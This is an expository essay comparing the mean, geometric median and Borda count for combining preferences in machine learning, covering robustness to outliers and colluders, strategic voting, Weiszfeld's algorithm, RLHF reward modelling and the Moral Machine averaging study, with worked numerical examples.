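# Combining preferences in machine learning: the mean, the geometric median and the Borda count

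## The mean, the geometric median and the Borda count

Preference aggregation combines the preferences of several people or other sources into one score, ranking or decision. Mathematicians have studied it since the eighteenth century, mostly with elections in mind. It comes up in machine learning because a training algorithm needs a single objective to maximize or minimize, and the sources of that objective often disagree.

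The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to shape how a language model behaves once it has learned to predict text. Labelers, the people who compare or score a model's outputs, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every output a score, and they then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The fitting usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that a labeler prefers output a to output b with probability

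1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of one point gives about 73 percent. The formula has no place for the identity of the labeler. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF methods assume one true reward function behind all the judgments, with some noise on top. If the labelers really want different things, that assumption is false, and the fitting step becomes an unacknowledged way of combining their preferences. They would rather have developers choose the combining rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the field that studies voting rules.

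A voter is any source of preferences to be combined with others, such as a labeler or other person, a language model that grades answers, a software agent, or an objective like speed or safety. The usual way to combine preferences is to take their mean. The geometric median and the Borda count are two alternatives that limit, in different ways, how much a single voter can change the result.

### Preferences as vectors and as rankings

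A preference vector is a list of numbers that represents one voter's preferences. The numbers may be scores for options, such as 9, 8 and 1 for answers A, B and C, or weights on objectives, such as 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on caution. A ranking gives only the order, such as A, then B, then C. Human feedback also comes as approvals, pairwise comparisons, partial rankings and imprecise ratings ("between 7 and 9"). Conitzer and colleagues list all of these as possible inputs, and most are looser forms of numbers or orderings.

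Sorting a vector of option scores gives a ranking, but the scores can't be recovered from the ranking. Scores of 9, 8 and 1 for options A, B and C give the same ranking as scores of 9, 2 and 1, although the first voter finds B nearly as good as A and the second finds it nearly as bad as C. Sorting discards that difference, along with any exaggeration in the scores. To get a ranking from a vector of weights, one must first use the weights to score the options. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 9 for caution scores 6.2, and an answer rated 8 and 4 scores 6.8, so this voter ranks the second answer higher.

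The voters in an aggregation method can be objectives instead of people. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty in a language model as several issues that one system must settle at once. Developers commonly combine such objectives with a weighted sum. Option a has a score uₖ(a) on each objective k, and its total is w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … with positive weights. Dividing every total by the sum of the weights gives a weighted mean, or the ordinary mean if the weights are equal, and leaves the order of the options unchanged. The weighted sum therefore has the same weaknesses as the mean. For example, an objective scored on a scale up to 1,000 can dominate others whose scales stop at 10. The Stanford chapter adds that the criteria may depend on each other, a problem that no choice of weights removes. A very helpful answer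 may necessarily carry some risk of harm, and then one cannot judge each criterion separately.

### The rules and where they come from

Suppose n voters report the vectors x₁, …, xₙ, and write ‖x − y‖ for the straight-line distance between two vectors. The mean is the coordinate-by-coordinate average,

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and it is also the point z that minimizes the sum of squared distances, ‖z − x₁‖² + … + ‖z − xₙ‖². Setting the derivative to zero shows why: the condition is (z − x₁) + … + (z − xₙ) = 0, and its solution is the average. Each term in the condition is the full gap between z and one report, which means that a report pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance. Take a voter who knows the sum S of all other reports and wants the mean to land on a target t. Reporting nt − S does it exactly, wherever t lies. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the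 Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call a rule with this property arbitrarily manipulable by a single voter.

The geometric median drops the squares. It is the point z that minimizes

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖.

The gradient of a plain distance is a vector of length one, however large the distance. So if z is at the minimum and does not coincide with a report, the unit vectors pointing from z to the reports sum to zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium in which every voter pulls the point toward their own vector with the same unit of force, and they find the rule attractive because they consider this fair. If z coincides with a report, that voter can hold it in place as long as the combined pull of the others is at most one unit.

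An old mechanical device finds the geometric median. A board has a hole at each voter's position, with a string through each hole. The strings are tied together in a knot above the board, and equal weights hang from their ends below. Friction aside, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median. Moving a hole further from the knot in the same direction doesn't change how hard its string pulls.

The problem is much older than machine learning. Pierre de Fermat posed it for three points in the seventeenth century, and Evangelista Torricelli solved it. If every angle of the triangle is below 120 degrees, the lines from the solution to the corners meet at 120 degrees. Otherwise, the solution is the corner with the largest angle. Alfred Weber studied a version with unequal transport costs in a 1909 book on where to locate industry, and researchers on facility location still call it the Fermat-Weber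 problem. A warehouse that serves several shops should stand at the geometric median if transport costs the same per mile to each.

The geometric median is unique unless all the reports lie on one line. On a line it is the ordinary median, and an even number of voters can then leave an interval of equally good answers. The geometric median has no general closed-form formula, so it is commonly computed with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, takes an average of the reports weighted by one divided by their distance from the guess, and repeats with the new point. Nearer reports therefore count more, and the answer is always some weighted average of the reports.

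The coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately, lacks that last property. Suppose three voters must divide a total weight of 1 among three objectives, and each puts all of it on a different one: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every coordinate is 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which gives no weight to any objective. The geometric median gives one third to each. The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes, while the geometric median depends only on distances and so rotates with the data. However, the coordinate-wise median is much simpler to compute.

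The Borda count works on rankings. An option gets one point for every option ranked below it, summed over voters:

Borda(a) = Σᵢ (number of options that voter i ranks below a).

With m options, a first place is worth m − 1 points and a last place nothing. Nicholas of Cusa described such a method in 1435, but it bears the name of Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, who brought it before the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. His target was plurality voting, in which each elector names one candidate. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, imagines 21 electors with these rankings:

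| Electors | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

Under plurality A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 electors put A last. The Borda count reverses the order, giving C 26 points, B 21 and A 16. If the electors instead vote on each pair of candidates, each candidate's votes add up to the same total. C gets 13 votes against A and 13 against B, for a total of 26. The totals match because a candidate earns one Borda point for each candidate ranked below it on a ballot, and each of those rankings is also one head-to-head vote. This pairwise form connects the Borda count to reward models, which developers train on head-to-head comparisons.

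Borda gave two arguments for making every step between places worth the same. The first is that a voter who ranks A, B, C gives us no reason to put B nearer to A than to C. This relies on our not knowing how strongly voters feel, so it fails once we know something about that. The second is that voters are equal, so a given place must count the same on every ballot. This argument is about fairness and seems sound enough.

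The Borda count is a mean. If each ballot is written as a vector of points, so that the ranking A, B, C becomes (2, 1, 0), the average over the 21 electors is the vector of Borda scores divided by 21. The Borda count differs from ordinary averaging in restricting what voters may report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents a framework by the economist Roger Myerson for a family of rules that add up the numbers each ballot assigns to the options. These rules differ only in which numbers a ballot may contain. A Borda ballot must use each of a fixed set of numbers exactly once. If ballots may contain any real numbers, the result is an unrestricted sum of utilities, and one voter can decide the outcome. Under the Borda count with m options and n voters, a voter who changes their ballot can shift an option's average by at most (m − 1)/n. The geometric median accepts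 any vector and protects against a single voter by limiting each vector's pull on the result.

### Outliers, corrupted reports and strategic voters

An extreme or suspicious report can have different origins. An honest outlier is a voter whose sincere preferences lie far from everyone else's, and a rule that reduces such a voter's influence may silence a minority that deserves to be heard. A corrupted report is one that may take any value, through error or malice, such as a typo, a broken measurement, a hijacked account, or a group of colluding accounts. Analysts assume nothing about the purpose of a corrupted report and prepare for the worst case. A strategic voter misstates their real preferences to get a better result, so the false report need not look extreme.

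A score of 0 for a rival's product may be a considered opinion, a typing error or a tactic, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Even so, each case calls for different remedies and assumptions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast the strategic setting with Byzantine learning, the study of training when some participants behave with arbitrary malice. Work on Byzantine learning usually assumes that most participants are honest. In the strategic setting, every participant may misreport their preferences to bring the result closer to their own target.

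The standard measure of a rule's robustness to corrupted reports is its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push its output arbitrarily far. A single report can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point with n voters is 1/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half. Each voter pulls it with the same unit force, and far from the honest reports, all the honest voters pull back in nearly the same direction, so a minority of colluders cannot outweigh them. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the output stays within some bounded region, which can be large enough to matter. Borda scores are always bounded, so the relevant measure for the Borda count is how many corrupted ballots it takes to change the winner or the ranking.

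For strategic voters the yardstick is strategyproofness. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting. When the result is a vector and voter i wants it as close as possible to a target t, this means that

‖f(t, others) − t‖ ≤ ‖f(s, others) − t‖

for every false report s and every set of reports by the others, where f is the rule. The two yardsticks measure separate things. A dictatorship, which always adopts the report of one fixed voter, is strategyproof, since the dictator gets exactly what they ask for and nobody else has any influence. Yet corrupting that one voter is enough to send the result anywhere. The geometric median withstands any corrupted minority and still fails to be strategyproof in two or more dimensions.

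### Condorcet winners and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Another test for ranking rules comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. In the table above, C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by 13 to 8. Some electorates have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and such a cycle, where three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. A developer who has collected everyone's ranking must therefore still choose a voting rule, and that choice can change the winner.

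The Borda count may not choose the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21, yet B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101. Many theorists consider this a defect because a majority would vote to replace B with A. The mathematician Donald Saari defends the result by setting aside 33 voters whose rankings form complete circles like the one above and so, he argues, cancel each other out. Of the remaining 48, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B. The defense is persuasive to anyone who accepts that those rankings cancel out, but an advocate of majority rule has little reason to accept this, since the 33 voters do not split evenly between A and B.

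The Borda count is also open to strategic voting. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, five voters rank four options, and C wins with 10 points to A's 9. One voter's true ranking is A, C, B, D. By reporting A, B, D, C instead, this voter takes two points from C, and A wins by 9 to 8. The voter already ranked A first, and changed the result by burying C, A's strongest rival.

No clever redesign of the ballot count removes this kind of opportunity altogether. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns rules that always select exactly one winner from three or more options and that allow voters any ranking whatever. As Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it, every such rule has at least one of these properties:

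- it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favorite always wins;
- it is imposing, meaning that some option can never win, whatever the ballots;
- it is manipulable, meaning that in some situation some voter gains by misreporting.

Few people would accept a rule with either of the first two properties, which leaves rules that voters can manipulate. The theorem does not establish how often voters have an opportunity to manipulate or how much they gain from it. Conitzer and Walsh still think the possibility is harmful, because well-informed voters can vote more effectively than others and because everyone spends effort on tactics that they could have put to better use.

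Relaxing the theorem's conditions can avoid its conclusion. Allowing randomness helps only a little. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule with a random element must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter or can only choose between two fixed options. Restricting the preferences helps more. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite on either side. Then, with an odd number of voters, choosing the median voter's favorite is strategyproof and always selects a Condorcet winner. Voters who each want a vector close to their own target have similarly restricted preferences, so the theorem does not by itself show that the geometric median can be manipulated.

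## What one extreme report does to each rule

Suppose five voters each report a vector of two numbers. Four are honest and report (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6), the corners of a square around (5, 5). The fifth reports (5 + D, 5), a point D units to the right of the center. The arithmetic is the same whether the numbers are scores for two options or weights on two objectives. By symmetry, the second coordinate is 5 under all three vector rules, so D can affect only the first.

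| D | Mean | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.62 | 6 |
| 100 | 25 | 5.62 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,005 | 5.62 | 6 |

The first coordinate of the mean is (4 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 5 + D)/5 = 5 + D/5, so one fifth of any exaggeration passes into the result, without limit. The coordinate-wise median is the third of the five sorted values, which stays at 6 once D reaches 1. The geometric median stops moving even earlier, at about 5.62.

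For a mild outlier, however, the mean moves the least of the three. At D = 1 it moves by 0.2, while the geometric median moves by 0.62 and the coordinate-wise median by 1. The mean moves farther than the geometric median only when D exceeds about 3.1. On these numbers, someone who expects moderate, honest disagreement and no gross errors has little reason to give up the mean.

### Pulling with unit force

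The figure of 5.62 comes from balancing the pulls. At the point (5 + a, 5), with a below D, the fifth voter pulls to the right with force 1. The two honest voters on the left pull partly to the left and partly up or down, and their vertical parts cancel. The same goes for the two on the right. The horizontal forces balance when

2(1 + a)/√((1 + a)² + 1) = 2(1 − a)/√((1 − a)² + 1) + 1.

The solution is a ≈ 0.624. At this point, the left pair pulls with a combined force of 1.70, which balances 0.70 from the right pair and 1 from the fifth voter. The equation does not contain D, so reports at D = 1 and D = 1,000,000 give exactly the same result. If D is below 0.624, the honest voters pull on the fifth report with a combined force of less than 1, which is too weak to move the median away from it, so the result is the fifth voter's own report.

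Only directions enter the balance, so a robot can find the geometric median without measuring distances, which it would need to find the mean. Cheah, Deghat and Guivant (2026), in *Bearing-Only Solution to the Fermat-Weber Location Problem for Unicycle Agent*, have a wheeled robot do this among fixed beacons. The robot observes the direction of each beacon and adds up the unit vectors pointing toward them. It sets its speed from the part of the sum along its heading and its turning rate from the part across it. They prove that the robot converges to the geometric median, provided that the median isn't at a beacon and the robot doesn't run into one on the way.

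The direction of an extreme report still matters. If the fifth voter reports (5 + D, 5 + D) with a large D, the geometric median moves to about (5.58, 5.58), which is 0.82 from the center instead of 0.62. The honest voters at (4, 6) and (6, 4) are on opposite sides of this diagonal. Near the center, they pull almost perpendicular to it, so they do little to limit the movement along it. The coordinate-wise median moves to (6, 6), which is 1.41 from the center.

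### More colluders at the same point

Now let several colluders join the four honest voters and all report (105, 5). The first coordinate of each result is:

| Colluders | Share of reports | Mean | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25 | 5.62 | 6 |
| 2 | 33% | 38.3 | 6.10 | 6 |
| 3 | 43% | 47.9 | 6.68 | 6 |
| 4 | 50% | 55 | 105 | anywhere from 6 to 105 |

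With k colluders, the force to the right is k instead of 1. The four honest voters pull the other way with a combined force that approaches 4 only at a distance, where their pulls are nearly parallel. With three colluders, the forces therefore balance at 6.68, a little outside the honest square. With four, they never balance, because the honest pulls are never perfectly parallel and always add up to less than 4. The median then moves all the way to the colluders' point, wherever that is.

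El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a minority of colluders can move the geometric median only a limited distance from where the honest reports alone would put it. This limit is proportional to the distance from that point to the farthest honest report, and it grows without bound as the colluders' share approaches half.

In the table, the coordinate-wise median does better than the geometric median against two or three colluders. I would not read much into this, since the colluders attack along one axis and the honest values happen to include two sixes. The example does show that two rules with the same breakdown point of one half can move by different amounts when fewer than half of the reports come from colluders.

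### The Weiszfeld iteration

Solving for the balance by hand was possible only because the example is symmetric. In general, setting the sum of the unit pulls to zero and rearranging gives

z = (x₁/d₁ + … + xₙ/dₙ) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ), where dᵢ = ‖z − xᵢ‖.

The distances on the right depend on the unknown z, so Weiszfeld's algorithm calculates them from its current guess for z.

Take D = 100 and start from the mean, (25, 5). The distances are 21.02 to each report on the left of the square, 19.03 to each on the right and 80 to the fifth. The weights are one divided by these distances: 0.0476, 0.0526 and 0.0125. The new first coordinate is

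(2 × 4 × 0.0476 + 2 × 6 × 0.0526 + 105 × 0.0125) / (2 × 0.0476 + 2 × 0.0526 + 0.0125) ≈ 10.92.

The distances from (10.92, 5) are 6.99, 5.02 and 94.08, and the second step gives 6.69. Three more steps give 5.84, 5.69 and 5.65, and the sequence then settles at 5.62. The sum of distances falls from 160.1 at the mean to 118.1 after one step and 106.5 after two, close to its minimum of 105.3.

The fifth report has 20 percent of the weight in the mean but 0.34 percent at the geometric median. If D were a million, the report's weight would be about ten thousand times smaller again, but its distance would be about ten thousand times greater, so the force, which is weight times distance, would stay at 1.

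Every step lowers the sum of distances unless the point has stopped moving. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem in the Light of Convex Analysis* (Nam, 2013) gives a short proof, following an earlier one by Kuhn. Let dᵢ be the old distances and eᵢ the distances after the step. The new point is the weighted average, so it minimizes the weighted sum of squares, and if the point has moved, Σ eᵢ²/dᵢ < Σ dᵢ²/dᵢ = Σ dᵢ. Since (eᵢ − dᵢ)² is never negative, eᵢ²/dᵢ is at least 2eᵢ − dᵢ. Combining these inequalities gives 2Σ eᵢ − Σ dᵢ < Σ dᵢ, or Σ eᵢ < Σ dᵢ.

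If a guess lands exactly on a reported vector, its distance to that vector is zero and the formula divides by zero. Weiszfeld claimed in 1937 that starting away from the reports was enough to guarantee convergence. Nam recounts that Kuhn corrected this in 1972, showing that the algorithm converges if none of its guesses coincides with a report and giving an example in which it fails.

Programmers have simple ways to handle a guess that lands exactly on a report, which would otherwise get an infinite weight. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a method for combining the scores of several AI judges, starts from the mean and replaces any distance below a small threshold with that threshold. *A De-singularity Subgradient Approach for the Extended Weber Location Problem* (2024) leaves out the report that the guess has hit and adds up the unit forces from the others to get their combined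 pull, F. If F is at most 1, the report is the geometric median and the search ends. Otherwise the next guess lies a fraction 1 − 1/F of the way toward the weighted average of the remaining reports. Suppose a guess lands on (6, 6) in the example with D = 100. The other four reports pull on it with a force of 1.86, and their weighted average is (5.48, 4.74), so the next guess goes 46 percent of the way there, to (5.76, 5.42).

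### When a majority agrees exactly

Because each voter pulls with unit force, a majority who report the same vector determine the geometric median, which not everyone will welcome. If three of five voters report the same vector, the other two can pull the median away from it with a combined force of at most 2, and the three can resist with a force of up to 3. The median therefore stays at the majority's vector whatever the other two report.

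Suppose three voters score option A at 6 and option B at 5, while the other two score A at 0 and B at 10. The mean scores are 3.6 for A and 7 for B, so B wins. The geometric median is (6, 5), so A wins. Under the geometric median, three voters with a mild preference overrule two with a strong one, and the scores of those two have no effect on the result.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether the scores are accurate. If the two voters were exaggerating, the geometric median has blocked a manipulation, but if A would do them serious harm, it has discarded important information that the mean reflects. The geometric median gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the reports, which are identical. Exact agreement will be rare among people who fill in long vectors of decimals, but it could easily occur with coarse rating scales or when several copies of one language model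 serve as voters.

### Burying a rival under the Borda count

Under the Borda count, a voter cannot give an option a score of a million. With four options, every ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. Then A gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13 points and B gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, so A wins. C has 5 points and D has none.

One of the two B supporters now reports B, C, D, A. B still gets 3 points from this voter, but A loses 2 points, and B wins by 12 to 11. The same voter could not have made D win, because a single ballot can give D at most 3 points and A keeps at least 10 whichever voter changes their ballot. If the five voters had reported utilities and the rule had been the mean, one report of 1,000 for D would have made D win. D would average at least 200 as long as nobody else gave it a negative score, while the others would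 average in the low single digits.

So the Borda count bounds the damage but rewards burying, which can backfire if everyone does it. If all five voters bury the rival of their favorite, three ballots read A, C, D, B and two read B, C, D, A. The totals are 9 for A, 6 for B, 10 for C and 5 for D. C wins, although all five voters sincerely prefer both A and B to it. Each tactical ballot raised C by one place, because moving the rival to last place moves the options below it up.

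The general weakness has a simple formula. Suppose that n honest voters all rank A first and B second among m options, and that k colluders put B first and A last. The totals are

A: n(m − 1)

B: n(m − 2) + k(m − 1)

B overtakes A when k(m − 1) > n, so the colluders must cast more than 1/m of all ballots. That threshold is 25 percent with four options, 10 percent with ten, and 1 percent with a hundred. An honest voter who ranks B immediately above A moves the gap between them by one point in B's favor, while a colluder moves it by m − 1 points.

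To lift the honest voters' last choice above A is much harder. That option has no points from the honest voters, and its total is k(m − 1) against n(m − 1) for A, so the colluders need more than half of the ballots. Both cases follow from one condition. If the honest ballots give A an average lead of L points per voter over some rival, the colluders must exceed a share of

L / (L + m − 1).

The threshold share of colluders is 1/m when L = 1 and one half when L = m − 1. Real voters are seldom unanimous. If some honest voters prefer B to A, L can fall below 1, and fewer colluders are needed. This happened in the five-voter example, where A led by a single point in total. More colluders are needed if most honest voters rank B well below A.

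Attackers can therefore also manipulate the Borda count by adding options. With only A and B on the ballot, the colluders would need a majority. Adding weak options that the honest voters place below B lowers that threshold without changing any voter's opinion of A or B. If the honest voters all report the same vector of scores, the geometric median stays at that vector until the colluders make up half of the reports, however many options the vector covers. This protection weakens when the honest voters disagree. In the square example, their average scores for the two coordinates were tied at 5, and one extreme report was enough to put the first ahead.

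### Milliseconds and seconds

An extreme report can come from an honest voter, or from something other than a person. Suppose a developer chooses among three systems, P, Q and R, by treating each of three objectives, accuracy, clarity and time saved, as a voter.

| Objective | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Time saved (milliseconds) | 10 | 30 | 50 |

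The sums are 11.2 for P, 31.6 for Q and 51.1 for R, so R wins. Time saved accounts for nearly all of each total, so the other two objectives have almost no effect. If the developer records the same times in seconds, as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, the sums become 1.21, 1.63 and 1.15. This change of unit alone makes Q the winner and moves R to last place.

The Borda count ignores the units because they don't affect the order within an objective. The systems rank P, Q, R on accuracy and R, Q, P on both clarity and time saved. The totals are 2 for P, 3 for Q and 4 for R, so R wins in either unit. But the Borda count also ignores the size of the differences, so it treats a step of 20 milliseconds, a step of 0.1 in clarity and a step of 0.6 in accuracy as equal. R scores only 0.2 on accuracy, far below the other two, while Q comes within 0.1 of the best on both accuracy and clarity. A developer who cares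 little about 20 milliseconds would sensibly choose Q.

A common fix for the sum is to rescale each objective so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The totals are then 1.00 for P, 2.19 for Q and 2.00 for R, whatever the unit of time. But the rescaled scores depend on which options are on the list. If the developer adds a fourth system with an accuracy of 0 and middling values on the other objectives, the accuracy scale extends down to 0, R's score for accuracy rises from 0 to 0.22, and Q and R tie at 2.22.

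Changing the unit of time changes the winner under the geometric median of the three objectives' vectors, as it does under the sum. With time in milliseconds, the vector (10, 30, 50) lies far from the other two. It pulls with only unit force, but its direction is enough to place the median exactly at the clarity vector, (0.3, 0.8, 0.9), and R wins. With time in seconds, the median is about (0.46, 0.61, 0.43), and Q wins. Limiting the force of an extreme vector does not remove the effect of its units, because they determine where the vector lies and therefore the direction in which it pulls.

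Changing the scale of one coordinate for all voters can also move the geometric median along other coordinates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with three vectors spaced evenly around a circle, whose geometric median is the center. Stretching the vertical axis tilts two of the pulls, so their horizontal parts no longer cancel the third. The median moves sideways, even though the horizontal values stay the same. The mean doesn't have this problem, because stretching an axis stretches the mean by the same factor along that axis only.

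Changing the units of one coordinate can greatly change the other coordinate of the geometric median. In the earlier example with four honest voters and a fifth at (105, 5), if the second coordinate is recorded in units one tenth the size, the honest reports become (4, 40), (4, 60), (6, 40) and (6, 60), and the fifth becomes (105, 50). The first coordinate of the mean is still 25, and that of the coordinate-wise median is still 6. The first coordinate of the geometric median rises from 5.62 to 7.62, well outside the honest range of 4 to 6. Most of each honest voter's unit force now pulls up or down, where the honest voters cancel each other out, so less of it resists the fifth voter.

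## Averaging moral preferences for self-driving cars

Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. A session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes, such as hitting a wall and killing the passengers or swerving and killing pedestrians. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could choose for the car. The system is meant for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

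### From 18 million choices to one vector

An outcome in their system is a list of 23 numbers: one for whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, one for whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, 20 for the number of victims of each type (man, girl, female doctor, dog and so on), and one for the total number of victims. A participant's preference vector has one weight for each number, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum. With a weight of −1 for each man killed and −2 for each girl, an outcome that kills two men and a girl scores −4.

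The fitting step assumes that a participant with preference vector β chooses outcome x over outcome z with probability

Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β · (x − z) is the gap between the two scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. For each participant, the fitted β is the vector that makes that person's actual choices most probable.

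Noothigattu and colleagues then took the mean of all 1.3 million vectors. A car cannot consult a million models in the split second it has to decide, but it can score a few outcomes with one vector and pick the highest. Because scores are linear in the weights, the mean vector gives each outcome the average of the scores it gets from the individual vectors. The researchers also prove that once a single model of this kind represents the whole population, the choice of voting rule no longer matters, because averaging the vectors has already settled any conflict between participants. Plurality, the Borda count and most other common rules all accept the outcome with the highest average score.

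To test the average, the researchers sampled rankings from the individual models, found the Borda winner, and checked whether the mean vector picked the same outcome. Across 3,000 test cases, it did so 98.2 percent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. With two outcomes, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the test shows that the mean vector usually reproduces the majority's choice. The score would not fall even if a minority lost every dispute.

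The individual vectors are also rough estimates. In simulations with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted vectors led to the same winner as the true ones only 74.6 percent of the time, and Moral Machine participants made only about 14 comparisons each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel much of the noise, and they cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that all the voters' vectors come from a common distribution. They also concede that people may object to a car that takes account of gender and profession, and that the features leave out the probability and degree of harm.

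Having so few answers causes another problem that particularly affects the mean. When a participant gives fewer answers than there are features, some vector will usually fit all the answers, and doubling its length makes them even more probable. The fitting criterion then sets no upper limit on the vector's length, but a longer vector has more influence on the mean.

### The minority's share of disputed cases

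Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this kind of average in a model with two groups, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, of length 1. Only the direction of the combined vector matters, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the order of the outcomes.

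If the angle between two preference vectors is ω, in radians, the chance that they rank a random pair of outcomes the same way is

(π − ω) / π.

A vector ranks x above y when it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference x − y. In the model, this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors separated by an angle ω disagree when x − y falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle ω. Together these wedges cover 2ω out of a full turn of 2π, so the chance of disagreement is ω/π. Vectors at right angles disagree on half of all pairs, and opposite vectors disagree on every pair.

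The mean points somewhere between the two groups, so whenever it disagrees with the majority it agrees with the minority. The minority's share of the disputed cases is therefore

(angle between mean and majority) / (angle between minority and majority).

If the majority's vector is (1, 0) and a 30 percent minority's is (0, 1), the two are 90 degrees apart and the mean is (0.7, 0.3). The mean lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector, about 26 percent of the angle between the two groups. If the minority's vector is instead (−0.866, 0.5), the groups are 150 degrees apart and the mean is (0.44, 0.15). It then lies only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, about 12.5 percent of the angle.

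| Angle between groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Angle of mean from majority | Disputed cases won by the 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority's share of influence shrinks as the disagreement grows, which is when it matters most. The mean lies 30 percent of the way along the straight line from the tip of the majority's vector to the tip of the minority's. The ends of that line are farther from the origin than its middle, so the first 30 percent of its length covers less than 30 percent of the angle between the vectors. When the vectors point in opposite directions, the line passes through the origin, and the mean is a shorter copy of the majority's vector.

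### When the groups misreport

Those figures are for groups that report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the groups as players in a game. Each group can report any vector of length 1, and it wants the mean to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

The majority can always make the mean point in its own true direction, whatever the minority reports. With α = 0.3, the mean is the sum of an arrow of length 0.3 from the minority and an arrow of length 0.7 from the majority. If the majority's arrow starts at the tip of the minority's, it can end anywhere on a circle of radius 0.7 around that tip. The origin is 0.3 from the center, so it lies inside the circle, and a ray from the origin in the majority's true direction must meet the circle. If the minority honestly reports (0, 1), the majority reports about (0.904, −0.429), which is tilted 25.4 degrees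 from its true direction, away from the minority's. The mean is then (0.632, 0), and the minority's share of disputed cases falls from 26 percent to zero.

The minority can't do the same, because its arrow is too short. The most it can turn the mean away from the majority's reported vector is

arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

which is 25.4 degrees for a 30 percent minority. It achieves this by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting mean.

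In a pure equilibrium, each group makes a single report rather than randomizing, and neither could gain by changing its report. The mean must then point in the majority's true direction, since otherwise the majority would change its report to put it there. So whenever a pure equilibrium exists, the majority wins every disputed case. At 150 degrees, for example, the minority reports a vector at 90 degrees to get the strongest sideways pull, the majority tilts its report by 25.4 degrees to cancel that pull, and the minority loses the 12.5 percent it had when both groups reported honestly.

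Feffer and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is below

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

or 154.6 degrees for a 30 percent minority. Suppose the angle is 160 degrees. The majority's true direction is 0 degrees, and it reports −25.4 to cancel a pull toward the minority at 160. The minority can now leave the mean at 0, which is 160 degrees from its own direction, or pull the other way and turn it to −50.8. Going around the back of the circle, −50.8 is only 149.2 degrees from the minority's direction, so the minority switches sides. The majority then has to tilt the other way, the minority switches back, and the reports never settle. The threshold falls as the groups become closer in size, to about 125 degrees for a 45 percent minority.

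The groups don't need leaders to coordinate this. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that it is enough for individuals to know the direction of the mean and the sizes of the groups. At a pure equilibrium, no member of the majority has anything to gain, and each member of the minority is already pulling in the most effective direction.

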